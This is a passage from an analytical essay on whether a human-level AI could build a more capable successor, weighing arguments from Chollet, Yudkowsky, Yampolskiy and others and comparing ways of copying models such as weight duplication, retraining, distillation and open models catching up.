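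Naam's example of Intel is good evidence that not every feedback loop leads to runaway growth, but it does little to show that a system can't build something better than itself. Intel repeatedly used its chips to design better ones. If we treat the company and its computers as one system, that system improved itself for decades.

Vinding concludes more broadly that new machines come from a huge collection of tools, and that human ingenuity is only one component. He argues that even with a million times as many programmers, hardware and energy would soon become the bottleneck, and removing it would require advancing the whole economy. Sotala (2017) makes a similar point with everyday objects in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*. No one could build a laptop or even a pencil alone, but most of us can easily buy one because we can use the work of people we have never met.

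All this shows that a builder needs tools, but not that a human-level AI would lack them. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", the ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technological artefacts. An engineer at an AI company has techne as well as intelligence because she works with code libraries, test programs and thousands of chips that other people made. A human-level AI with access to the same tools would have much the same techne. Most of an AI researcher's tools are already software, so giving an AI access to them would be easier than giving it a plumber's tools.

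In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) makes a newer argument similar to Chollet's. He accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves, but doubts that automated research inside a data centre would quickly produce a superintelligence good at everything. He argues that a system gets good at solving problems only by encountering them, and that finding them requires slow, expensive contact with the real world.

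MIRI's earlier answer to Cegłowski suggests that machines could get some of that experience faster than people do. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years handles 100,000 visits. MIRI estimates that Britain's National Health Service handles about as many in 3.6 hours, so one year of its records would contain roughly 50,000 years of a doctor's experience. But the records only cover the treatments doctors chose, and a system that learns from them cannot try a different one and see what happens. Reed's point therefore has some force for medicine but less for AI research, because many of that field's problems arise inside the data centre.

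### Replies from Yudkowsky and Barak

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, answered Chollet in detail in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which MIRI also published. He says that he is judging Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion. Even if his refutations succeed, they don't show that a human-level AI could build a better one.

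Yudkowsky begins with Chollet's claim that general intelligence does not exist. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats chance when we average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that the real world isn't a random sample of all possible problems, because it contains patterns. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule for predicting coin flips. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

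P(heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

With no flips yet, P is 1/2. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is about 2/3. Someone who always predicts heads with probability 0.73 will do slightly better if the coin has that bias, but Laplace's rule works reasonably well whatever the bias is. This makes it a more general predictor in any world where past flips are evidence about future ones. People are more general still. If a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, a person soon predicts each flip correctly, while Laplace's rule settles on 1/3 for heads.

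This reply succeeds because intelligence can be general enough for practical purposes without working on every conceivable problem. The reply doesn't establish how general a particular system is, but a human-level AI can, by definition, do the intellectual work of the people it matches.

Yudkowsky also rejects the evidence from IQ. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, and it could not have contained much complex machinery that others lack. Suppose a mental ability needed ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population. Only (1/2)¹⁰ of people, or about one in a thousand, would have all ten, so natural selection would have little chance to favour the combination. Complex machinery therefore tends to be shared by the whole species, and people differ mainly in small ways. If that is right, the modest gap between an average person and a genius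 is very weak evidence of what minds built differently could do.

That is a good reason to think intelligence above the human level is possible. It is less helpful for judging whether a human-level AI could build it. By assumption, such an AI is no better at research than the people it matches, so it gains nothing directly from the fact that better minds are possible.

A similar difficulty affects Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees. He observes that no chimpanzee has built a rocket, but this doesn't show that no human can walk on the Moon. The comparison refutes any rule that the failures of one kind of mind limit every other kind. Chollet could answer that no human has built a rocket alone either, since the Moon landing took writing, mathematics, industry and a very large staff. Both the brain and the culture seem necessary, since a chimpanzee brought up among engineers would not become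 an engineer, and neither would a person brought up alone in a forest. Humans are also much more capable than chimpanzees, while the AI in question is only as capable as a person.

Yudkowsky next considers Chollet's contrast between one mind and a civilisation. He says the conclusion that no single AI could build a better one needs a premise such as "no single system can get much further on a problem than civilisation has". That premise is false, because AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, took three days to surpass the huge body of knowledge that human players had built up. The chess computer Deep Blue had already provided a counterexample in the 1990s. Yudkowsky asks why building AI should be an exception.

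A plausible reply is that Go has fixed rules and a program can find out who won as soon as a game ends, whereas tests in AI research are slow, costly and open to dispute. A team of people also designed AlphaGo Zero and supplied its chips, so the program outdid civilisation at playing Go but not at making Go programs. Yudkowsky's examples refute the general rule but don't settle whether it holds for building AI.

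He then asks why a system with a larger and faster brain, specialised for programming, would not get more done than the whole of human civilisation. But such a system would already be far beyond human level, and whether a human-level AI could produce one is the point in dispute.

Yudkowsky's thought experiment about speed is more useful. It responds to Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but have ordinary access to computers. He guesses that progress might be 50 times faster rather than 1,000, because the researchers would have to wait for their experiments. He also guesses that giving ordinary researchers computers that are 1,000 times faster would speed up progress by at most 5 times. He has no data for either figure, but it is hard to believe that much faster researchers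 would make no difference, so thinking must be part of what limits progress. The example doesn't show that an AI that thinks at human speed would make much difference.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, writing on the blog *Windows on Theory*, takes a position between the two. He agrees with Chollet that individuals have rarely changed history through intelligence alone, and mentions the sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he thinks a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were large and fast enough. He also thinks scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use their discoveries to make better tools, such as computer simulations for physics. He expects the acceleration to continue mainly through such tools, not through simulated geniuses.

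Barak's view fits the way AI companies work, since their researchers use each generation of software to help develop the next. But his view depends on whether science is accelerating, which the three writers disagree about. Yudkowsky broadly accepts Chollet's picture of recent steady progress in fields such as physics and medicine, but blames human bureaucracies for the lack of acceleration. The disagreement is about pace, and even a field that improves at a steady rate produces better systems than it had before.

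### The argument after someone has succeeded

People have so far failed to build general intelligence, but a human-level AI could try to build its successor only after they had succeeded. By then, its makers would know at least one method that works.

Laplace's rule estimates the chance of success from past attempts, so the result depends heavily on which attempts we count. Suppose ten billion people have lived without building a mind. If we count each of them as a failed attempt, the next person's chance is about one in ten billion. But the rule assumes that the next attempt is like the earlier ones, and almost none of those people tried or had a computer to try with. None of them had a working recipe for a human-level AI. If we count only attempts that began with such a recipe, there have been none, and the rule gives a probability of 1/2, which reflects only the lack of data.

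Flight followed this pattern. Nobody flew a powered aeroplane under proper control before the twentieth century, despite centuries of interest. Within about ten years of the Wright brothers' flight in 1903, factories in several countries were making aeroplanes. The people who built them were no cleverer than their ancestors, but they knew that flight was possible and roughly how to achieve it.

The point about timing only partly answers the sceptic, however. Building a human-level AI would disprove the claim that people cannot build general intelligence, but not the sceptic's premise that nobody can build an intelligence greater than their own. If the AI matches a typical adult, the researchers who made it are still better at research than it is. If it matches a top researcher, many of its makers have helped to build something better at research than themselves, but the best of them have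 only built an equal. To reject the sceptic's premise, we also need evidence that the method used to build the AI can produce something more capable, which is why Chalmers relies on extendible methods.

The AI also has to know the method. A company could run a human-level AI without giving it access to the method used to train it. The AI would know that someone had succeeded and could read the published research, but it would have to rediscover the rest. It would still have a better starting point than anyone had before the first success.

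Two parts of the sceptic's case survive. Thousands of people will probably build the first human-level AI, using expensive data centres and many years of earlier research, so Chollet could still truthfully say that no single person designed it. Matching one of those people would also be no evidence that an AI could replace the rest.

The makers of a human-level AI will probably have trained it without fully understanding how it works, so the word "design" in the sceptic's argument is misleading. The AI could therefore repeat what they did without understanding any more than they do, but it would depend on expensive experiments as much as they did.

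### Brains, code and weights

People might also have failed because they can do little to change their own brains. Cegłowski says that he cannot find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he is the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived. Brains are too interconnected for that, and he thinks AI systems may be as well. A rapid intelligence explosion would require the AI to have some feature that it could keep improving to get better at self-improvement, and he sees no reason to expect such a feature.

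MIRI's response is that people and programs differ in this respect. Someone who discovers a better way to build neurons probably can't use it in their own head. A program that finds a quicker way to do its arithmetic can install the change and restart, or copy its code to make a "child" program. The difference is large, but it varies with the kind of change:

| What the builder wants to do | A person, with their own brain | A program, with its own code and weights |
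|---|---|---|
| Keep a copy before making a change | Not possible | Easy, given storage |
| Undo a change that goes wrong | Often not possible | Restore the saved copy |
| Read the individual parts | Only in small samples or indirectly | Every line of code and every weight |
| Know what each part does | Poorly | Fairly well for code, poorly for weights |
| Change the parts directly | Surgery and drugs, which are crude tools | Any line or weight, with access to the files |
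| Improve through learning | Years of study and practice | Further training, limited by compute and data |
| Compare several altered versions | Not possible | Possible, if there is compute to run them |

The program has the advantage almost everywhere, but the table also shows where Cegłowski has a point. A program can save and restore its files perfectly and change any of its weights in an instant, but it is unlikely to know which changes would improve it. The weights interact, so an edit that helps with one task may harm another.

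Cegłowski wrote in 2016 that trained systems are opaque, and that there is no place to "tweak" them to make them better, short of retraining them on more data. Retraining turned out to be an important exception. Developers have used it to make models much more capable, and an AI could use the same training software without knowing what each weight does.

MIRI's example of quicker arithmetic is in itself a gain in speed, not capability. A better learning algorithm could improve a trained model's answers, but usually only after someone at least partly retrains the model.

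A model that runs on a company's servers also may not have access to the file that contains its own weights, since the company can decide whether to grant it. Chalmers would probably count a refusal as one of his defeaters, but it would still stop the model from changing itself.

But a human-level AI trying to build a more capable one can leave its own weights alone and train a separate model, as its makers did. Cegłowski's surgeon has to operate on his own brain, so one slip could leave him unable to continue. An AI that trains a bad successor can delete it, keep its notes and try again, for as long as it can afford more training runs.

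## Whether anything can make a thing more capable than itself

Some writers suspect that nothing can make a thing more capable than itself. If they are right, an AI could not build a more capable one even if it could delete its failures and try again. Yampolskiy (2015) collected many arguments for this view in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. He was mainly interested in systems that keep getting better at improving themselves, but several of the arguments would rule out even one more capable successor.

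### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann discussed the question in lectures in the late 1940s. He noticed that two opposite answers both seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another apparently needs a complete description of it and rules for assembling it. This suggests that machines can only make machines simpler than themselves. But living things make others like themselves, and today's organisms descend from much simpler ones.

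To see how a machine might do the same, von Neumann imagined one floating in a container among a practically unlimited supply of simple parts, such as rigid bars, switches and devices that weld things together. One unit of the machine builds whatever a coded tape describes. Another unit copies the tape without interpreting it, and a controller runs the two in order. If the tape describes all three units, the machine builds a duplicate of itself and gives it a copy of the tape. If someone adds a description of another device, D, to the tape, the machine builds a duplicate that also has D, a working part the parent lacked.

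Von Neumann concluded that there is a minimum level of complication below which automata can only build simpler automata, and above which they can build equally or more complex ones. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he said that above this level the process could become "explosive". He guessed that the minimum would be in the millions of parts, but had no good estimate and admitted that nobody had yet defined complication correctly. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later proved a formal version, in which most systems produce descendants less capable of reproducing than themselves, and only systems past a threshold avoid this decline.

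The construction refutes the rule that a product must be simpler than its maker. It doesn't show whether intelligence has a similar threshold, or which side of it a human-level AI would fall on. Such an AI could already build any software it could specify, because an ordinary computer will run whatever program it writes. The hard part would be finding a D worth adding, whereas von Neumann's machine is given D by someone else.

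### Description length

A more exact argument comes from the mathematics of information. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a file x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Suppose a program p prints another program q with no other input. One way to print q is to take the shortest description of p and add a fixed instruction to run the result. Therefore

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c

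where c is the length of the fixed instruction, which is the same for every p and q. So the shortest description of q can exceed that of p by no more than a constant.

Yampolskiy reports a related result by Matt Mahoney about a chain of programs in which each writes the next. Anyone who has the first program can recreate the nth by running the chain, and the only other information they need is n. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so the nth program can contain only about that much more information than the first. After a million generations the gain is roughly 20 bits, about as much as three letters of text take up.

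This rule doesn't prevent self-improvement, because description length doesn't measure what a program can do. A record of a billion coin tosses has an enormous Kolmogorov complexity but can't do anything. A chess program that searches every continuation to the end of the game could be very short, and with unlimited time it would play perfectly. With an hour per move it would be useless, while a program of similar length with a cleverer search might beat a grandmaster. A weak program could therefore print a much stronger one without breaking the rule.

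The rule also allows a program to take in information from outside. If p works on data d, the limit becomes

K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(d) + c

Suppose an engineer writes a 100-kilobyte training script that produces a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each. The weights take up 140 gigabytes, 1.4 million times as much as the script. Most of the extra information can come from the training text. If the script reads 10 trillion word fragments of about four bytes each, it processes 40 terabytes of text, and the weights gradually record patterns in that text. The random-looking numbers that training starts with add very little information, because software can generate them all from a "seed" a few bytes long.

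AlphaZero is a harder case because it used no human games. It learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are short. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that its weights take up megabytes and play at a superhuman level, although by the usual measures it learned almost nothing. They trace this puzzle to the measures' assumption that whoever holds the information has unlimited computing power. Someone who has only the algorithm must run it for thousands of hours on specialised chips to get the weights. The computation added hardly any information in Kolmogorov's sense, but it made the consequences of the rules usable. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes the same point about physics, where a simulation can reveal structure that was only implicit in its inputs.

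Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A simple rule updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With one rule the models quickly learned all there was to learn, and with another they made no progress because they couldn't distinguish the result from noise. With a third they kept improving and learned a good deal of structure. All three rules are equally short, so a program's length is a poor guide to how much a learner can learn from running it.

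In another experiment, they tested whether a model can learn a skill that the source of its data never used. Their program produced sequences of eight symbols by looking up, in a table, how likely each symbol was to follow the last. The model saw only part of the table and learned to infer the rest from the sequence. Similarly, a detective novelist may choose the murderer first, while the reader has to work out who it was. The experiment weakens the argument that a model trained on human writing can never exceed human ability, but it is a small, artificial case and doesn't show how far beyond the best human thinking a model could get this way.

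*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves that no deterministic procedure can increase the information one object contains about another by more than a constant, and that random guessing has only a negligible chance of helping. A system that has only its files therefore cannot discover how patients will react to a drug if nothing in the files bears on it. But it can find out whether a new training recipe works better than an old one by running both, because the answer is a fact about a computation. Many of the unknowns in AI research can be settled this way, and a system building a more capable AI is likely to run short of compute before it reaches any limit on information.

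Some sceptics accept that these laws leave room for improvement. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that language models trained only to predict text will not reach a singularity by improving themselves. But they describe the conservation of information as an upper limit, and say their thesis is narrower than a proof of impossibility.

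### Building without understanding

People sometimes say that a mind can never understand itself, and so could never design a better one. Yampolskiy calls this the "Munchausen obstacle", after the baron who claimed he pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and a cleverer animal has a more complicated brain to understand. If the difficulty of understanding oneself grows faster than intelligence, a system that fully understands itself could lose that understanding by improving.

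This may well be true of complete understanding, but evolution produced human minds without understanding anything. Animals had young that differed slightly from one another, and those that coped better with their surroundings left more descendants. Chalmers argues that if a process with no intelligence or foresight could produce human-level intelligence, people, who have both, should in principle be able to do it much faster. Evolution also shows that a process without understanding can get information from the environment. The environment determined which young left more descendants, so no parent had to know which was the best design.

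Evolution disproves the general claim that only an understanding mind can produce a mind, but it doesn't show that a human-level AI could build a more capable AI in the same way. Evolution had billions of years and vastly more organisms than any company could simulate in detail. It may also have needed extraordinary luck, an objection Chalmers anticipates. He counts evolution as at most an indirect example of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, because he uses "creating" to mean something more direct.

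Trained networks are a more direct example, because engineers build them without a theory of intelligence. AlphaZero's developers could not play chess at its level or write down the strategies stored in its weights. An AI that trained its successor would not need to understand its own mind either, although AlphaZero surpassed its makers at chess and not at AI research.

Yampolskiy also argues that a system holding a complete model of itself has no memory left to record what the model does, and that any memory it adds becomes part of the system it has to model. This rules out a system completely simulating itself, but a builder doesn't need to do that to train a separate network.

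He then gives a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program R cannot solve some problem X. If R changes its own code and then solves X, the change could count as part of R's method for solving X, so R could solve X all along. This contradicts the assumption, so R cannot make such a change. Put informally, a system that can produce a more intelligent one must already be as capable as the system it produces.

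The proof uses "can solve" in two senses. Suppose R cannot solve X in a day, but can spend a year training a successor that solves it in a day. If the time limit is a day, the successor is more capable and there is no contradiction. If R may take a year and build helpers, then R could solve X all along. But in that sense, the engineers who built the first champion chess computer could already play chess as well as it did. The proof also leaves out anything R might learn from new data while it works.

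Yampolskiy treats all this as an open question. He has stronger arguments about physical limits on computation and about problems that leave no room for improvement, such as checkers, where a computer has already found perfect play. But he thinks today's systems are probably very far below the upper limits, and that even improvement that eventually stopped could produce something that looked superintelligent to us.

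### Telling whether a successor is better

A builder that does not understand its products needs some way to choose between them. Choosing is often easier than producing them. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes searching, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. A program can check a long mathematical proof line by line even if it could never have found the proof, and a poor chess player can see who has won.

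An AI could test its successor in the same way, by giving it problems with answers that are easy to check and comparing the scores. It doesn't have to be as capable as its successor to do this, just as someone with a stopwatch can time a much faster runner. Small improvements are still hard to detect. If one model answers 60% of 500 questions correctly and another answers 62%, the gap could easily be due to chance, because the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 3 points. Each model would have to answer about 4,800 questions before a 2-point gap equaled two standard deviations, assuming the scores are independent.

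Yampolskiy mentions an objection based on Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has a property such as being very intelligent. This would matter to a builder that searched through arbitrary programs and wanted certainty about each one. Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid the problem. A builder needs only good evidence about a few candidates, which it can get by running them.

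His practical objections are harder to answer. A new version may be better at chess and worse at poker, so the builder has to decide how much each skill matters. Small bugs that no test detects may pile up over several generations. He also considers testing for intelligence above the tester's own level an unsolved problem. The stopwatch method works only when someone can recognise a correct answer. It works for a program with a clear specification, but much less well for a ten-year research plan, where a judge may prefer the plan that sounds most like its own thinking.

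Zenil and colleagues think the main bottleneck is finding out which of a model's proposals are good, since current models can easily produce code, proofs and designs. If the same family of models proposes a change, sets the target and evaluates the result, a higher score may only mean that the models' outputs have become more consistent with one another. The researchers therefore require a check that can prove the system wrong, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a measurement of performance against an independent standard. A human-level AI could use all of these. The requirement rules out a system that relies only on its own judgments, and it suggests that improvement will come most easily where outside checks are easy to run.

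### The Löbian obstacle

Proving that a successor will always reason correctly is much harder than testing it. The LessWrong entry *tiling agents* describes agents that make similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which then do the same. The "Löbian obstacle" arises when the first agent requires a proof that it can trust all the conclusions its successors will reach.

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T, which includes ordinary arithmetic, and acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal. It is considering a successor that also reasons in T and acts on its own proofs. The agent cannot check all those proofs in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that for every statement φ, if T proves φ, then φ is true. The logician Martin Löb showed that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ itself. Let φ be "0 = 1". If T proved the guarantee for this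 statement, it would also prove that 0 = 1, so a consistent T cannot provide the guarantee.

The agent could approve a successor that used a weaker system that T can prove sound. But that successor could approve only one with a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that a machine considering changes to its own code has the same problem, because it cannot even affirm that its current reasoning is sound.

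The obstacle also applies when an agent wants to approve an exact copy of itself, which is as capable as the original. So it limits what an agent can prove but doesn't prevent the agent from building something better. Developers have released more capable models based on tests, without ever having a proof that a new model reasons correctly. An AI that accepted strong evidence in place of proof could do the same. The obstacle is more serious for anyone who wants a guarantee that a long series of successors will keep the original goals.

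Researchers have looked for ways around it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that have strong evidence for their beliefs but do not always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem cannot be derived in their logic. Other proposals limit self-modification. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, and a comment on the Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* favours keeping some "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm. An AI restricted in this way could still train a much more capable model, as long as the fixed part of the algorithm was general enough.

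## What copying a successful model involves

Even if an AI can prove very little about its successors, it can start from a system that works, such as itself. People who argue that a human-level AI could build a better one rely heavily on this head start, because they think copying a working machine is much easier than inventing it. How much easier depends on what "copying" means. People use the word for at least five activities, ranging from one that takes almost no effort to one that repeats much of the original research.

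| What the copier does | What the copier must have | Main cost | How close the result comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs another instance | Access to chips that already hold the weights | Chip time and electricity | The same model |
| Duplicates the weights | The file, and chips with enough memory to load it | More chips | The same model, which the copier can now also alter |
| Retrains from a known recipe | The recipe, the data and the chips for a full training run | One training run, without the research that led to it | Similar ability, different weights |
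| Distils | Many outputs of the original, and another model to train on them | A short training run and the price of the outputs | Close on some tasks and clearly worse on others |
| Rebuilds independently | Researchers, chips for experiments, and the knowledge that someone has succeeded | Much of the original research | Anything from well short of the original to better |

### Instances and weights

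A company running a chatbot loads the model's weights onto a set of chips, which then work on many users' conversations at once. To run another instance, the company only has to start another conversation and pay for the chip time. The new instance has the same abilities as the others because it uses the same weights, though it may have read different text since it started.

When those chips are fully occupied, the company has to load the weights onto more of them, which means copying a file. The file's size is not much of an obstacle. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that anyone can download. At two bytes each, the weights would take up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer them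 in about 75 minutes. Running the model is more demanding, because just holding the weights would take 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, although developers can reduce the number by storing each weight less precisely.

This kind of copying costs far less than building a leading system, so the defenders' claim is clearly true of it. A copy of the weights also contains everything the original learned in training, so a company that has trained one model can have a second, equally skilled one within hours, whereas a medical school needs as many years to train its second surgeon as its first.

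Whoever has the file of weights can also train the model further or use it as the starting point for a larger one. But the file doesn't show how the developers chose the data or which experiments failed before one worked, so someone who has only the weights can't repeat the training.

### Why nobody can copy a brain

Nobody can read a brain as a computer reads a file. This helps explain why, as sceptics could point out, having a working example of general intelligence in their own heads has never enabled people to make another. To emulate a particular brain, engineers would have to record how its neurons connect, how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience, and then simulate all of this. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections.

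In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, which they cut into very thin slices and photographed with an electron microscope. The images took up 1.4 petabytes, 250 times the size of Kimi K3's weights at two bytes per weight. A whole brain is more than a million times larger than the sample.

A wiring map alone would not be enough either. Biologists published a nearly complete map of the 302 neurons of a small worm, *C. elegans*, in 1986. For decades, nobody could reproduce the worm's full behaviour from it, partly because the map does not show how strong the connections are or whether they excite or inhibit. Researchers who simulated a fruit fly's brain with simplified neurons had more success, correctly predicting some of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming, but their simulation is still far from a working copy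 of a fly's mind.

A working example is easy to copy only if the copier can read it exactly and has something to run the copy on. Trained models meet both conditions, because developers store the weights as numbers from the start and run them on standard chips. No one can yet read a brain exactly or run a copy of one, so people's inability to copy their own brains is poor evidence about whether an AI could copy itself.

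### Retraining from a recipe

The best-documented case of retraining is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy worked out the original price in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI used 32 specialised chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip per hour:

32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000

Karpathy also runs a public contest to match GPT-2 as quickly as possible, as part of *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), a free set of programs for training small language models. A new model has to beat GPT-2's score on 22 tests. In January 2026 this took 3.04 hours on a machine with eight modern chips and cost about $73. By March it took 2.02 hours and cost about $48, roughly 900 times less than in 2019.

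The $48 model cost about a nine-hundredth as much as GPT-2 largely because engineers improved chips, data and training methods in the seven years between them. Repeating OpenAI's training run in 2019 would still have cost about $43,000, so the drop in price does not show how much copying saves. One change in the contest, a switch to a better collection of training text, cut the training time by about 27%. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a study of a similar contest between 2024 and 2026, found that nearly all the time saved came from methods that need less calculation, while software that uses the chips better made training only about 1.1 times faster. The $48 model matches GPT-2's total score, but it has different weights and learned from different text, so it will not give the same answers.

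Someone with the complete recipe for a successful model can skip the experiments behind it, which avoids a large expense even if they pay full price for the training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments and less on final training runs. The copier still needs the data, the chips and time for the training run, which can take three months for a leading model. They may also lack know-how that the original team never wrote down.

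AI companies rarely publish complete recipes for their best models, so outsiders can seldom copy those models by retraining them. A human-level AI working for the company that made it could do so if the company gave it the recipe. To produce another model as capable as itself, though, copying its weights would take far less compute. Retraining becomes useful when the AI changes part of the recipe, because it can then compare the new model with one it knows how to make.

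### Distillation

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities its teacher gave to every possible next word. Outsiders usually see only the teacher's finished text, and people now call training on that text distillation too. The copier needs only a large number of the teacher's answers, not its weights or training recipe.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried this with R1, a model that reasons step by step, which it released in January 2025. As teacher it used R1 itself, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them at a time. The students were smaller models from the Qwen2.5 series, which another company, Alibaba, had already trained. Epoch AI compares their scores on a mathematics competition for school pupils (AIME), a larger set of competition problems (MATH) and a set of multiple-choice questions in advanced science (GPQA):

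| Model | Weights in use at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Second student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Third student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The copy matches the teacher more closely on some tests than on others. The smallest student scores 86% as high as the teacher on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME. On GPQA, a four-choice test, it does little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The MATH result alone would therefore overstate how much of the teacher's ability DeepSeek transferred to the smallest model.

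DeepSeek trained the students on about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). That is 4 billion tokens in all, while large pre-training runs use trillions. But Alibaba had already pre-trained the students, so the copier in this case needed a good model of its own to start with.

There is less evidence about the most capable models. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. If each contained around 10,000 tokens, MiniMax would have had 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to train R1's student models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. However, the accusation comes from a competitor, and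 even if accurate, it doesn't show how much the data improved MiniMax's models.

Epoch AI also estimates the gain from distillation in other ways. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, although smaller models often do much worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. It also expects that developers who want strong reasoning across many kinds of task will still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves.

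A human-level AI could distil itself into a smaller model that needs less compute, so more copies could run on the same chips. The copies would normally be somewhat less capable than the original model.

### Rebuilding what someone else has built

A rival without the weights, the recipe or the outputs can still benefit from knowing that such a model can be built. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because other laboratories put more effort into an idea once someone has shown that it works.

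One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. About seven months after it appeared, a small academic team published a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 worked and knew its broad design, but not its exact structure or the details of its training. Working from this, they trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 chips, and it scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

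Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI released a preview of the first, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, though it calls the figure for o1 speculative. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but found that it did not fully catch up. It also found that GPT-4 had been harder to match, and that an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, did so only after more than a year.

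In these cases the imitators had skilled researchers and their own chips, and they made many discoveries themselves. They knew which direction to take because they knew someone had already succeeded, and this probably saved them a lot of failed experiments.

### What the lag of open models measures

People often use the gap between open and closed models to show how quickly others can copy a breakthrough. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, while a closed model's developer keeps them private. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

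Their standard for catching up was lenient. They recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

Edwards and Emberson also give two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones, and companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by task. Open models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

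A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. Using another index, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Both scored about 51, but by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Even a perfectly measured lag would differ from the time it takes to copy a model, because companies that are catching up do more than copy. *Are open models catching up*, a SemiAnalysis comparison of open and closed models, describes the gap widening when a leading company makes an advance and closing as other companies work out what it did and reproduce it, often with the help of distillation. Those companies also read published research, hire people from their rivals and run their own experiments. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the developer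 of the GLM models, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They would have no reason to do this if they could simply copy a finished training method.

A developer that matches a rival's closed model within four months of its release must usually have been working on a similar model already, or have improved an existing one through post-training. If a training run takes three months, a developer that started from nothing on the release date would have only one month for everything else. The closed model may also have been ready for some time before its release. The lag is the difference between two release dates, and it can be short even if neither company learned anything from the other.

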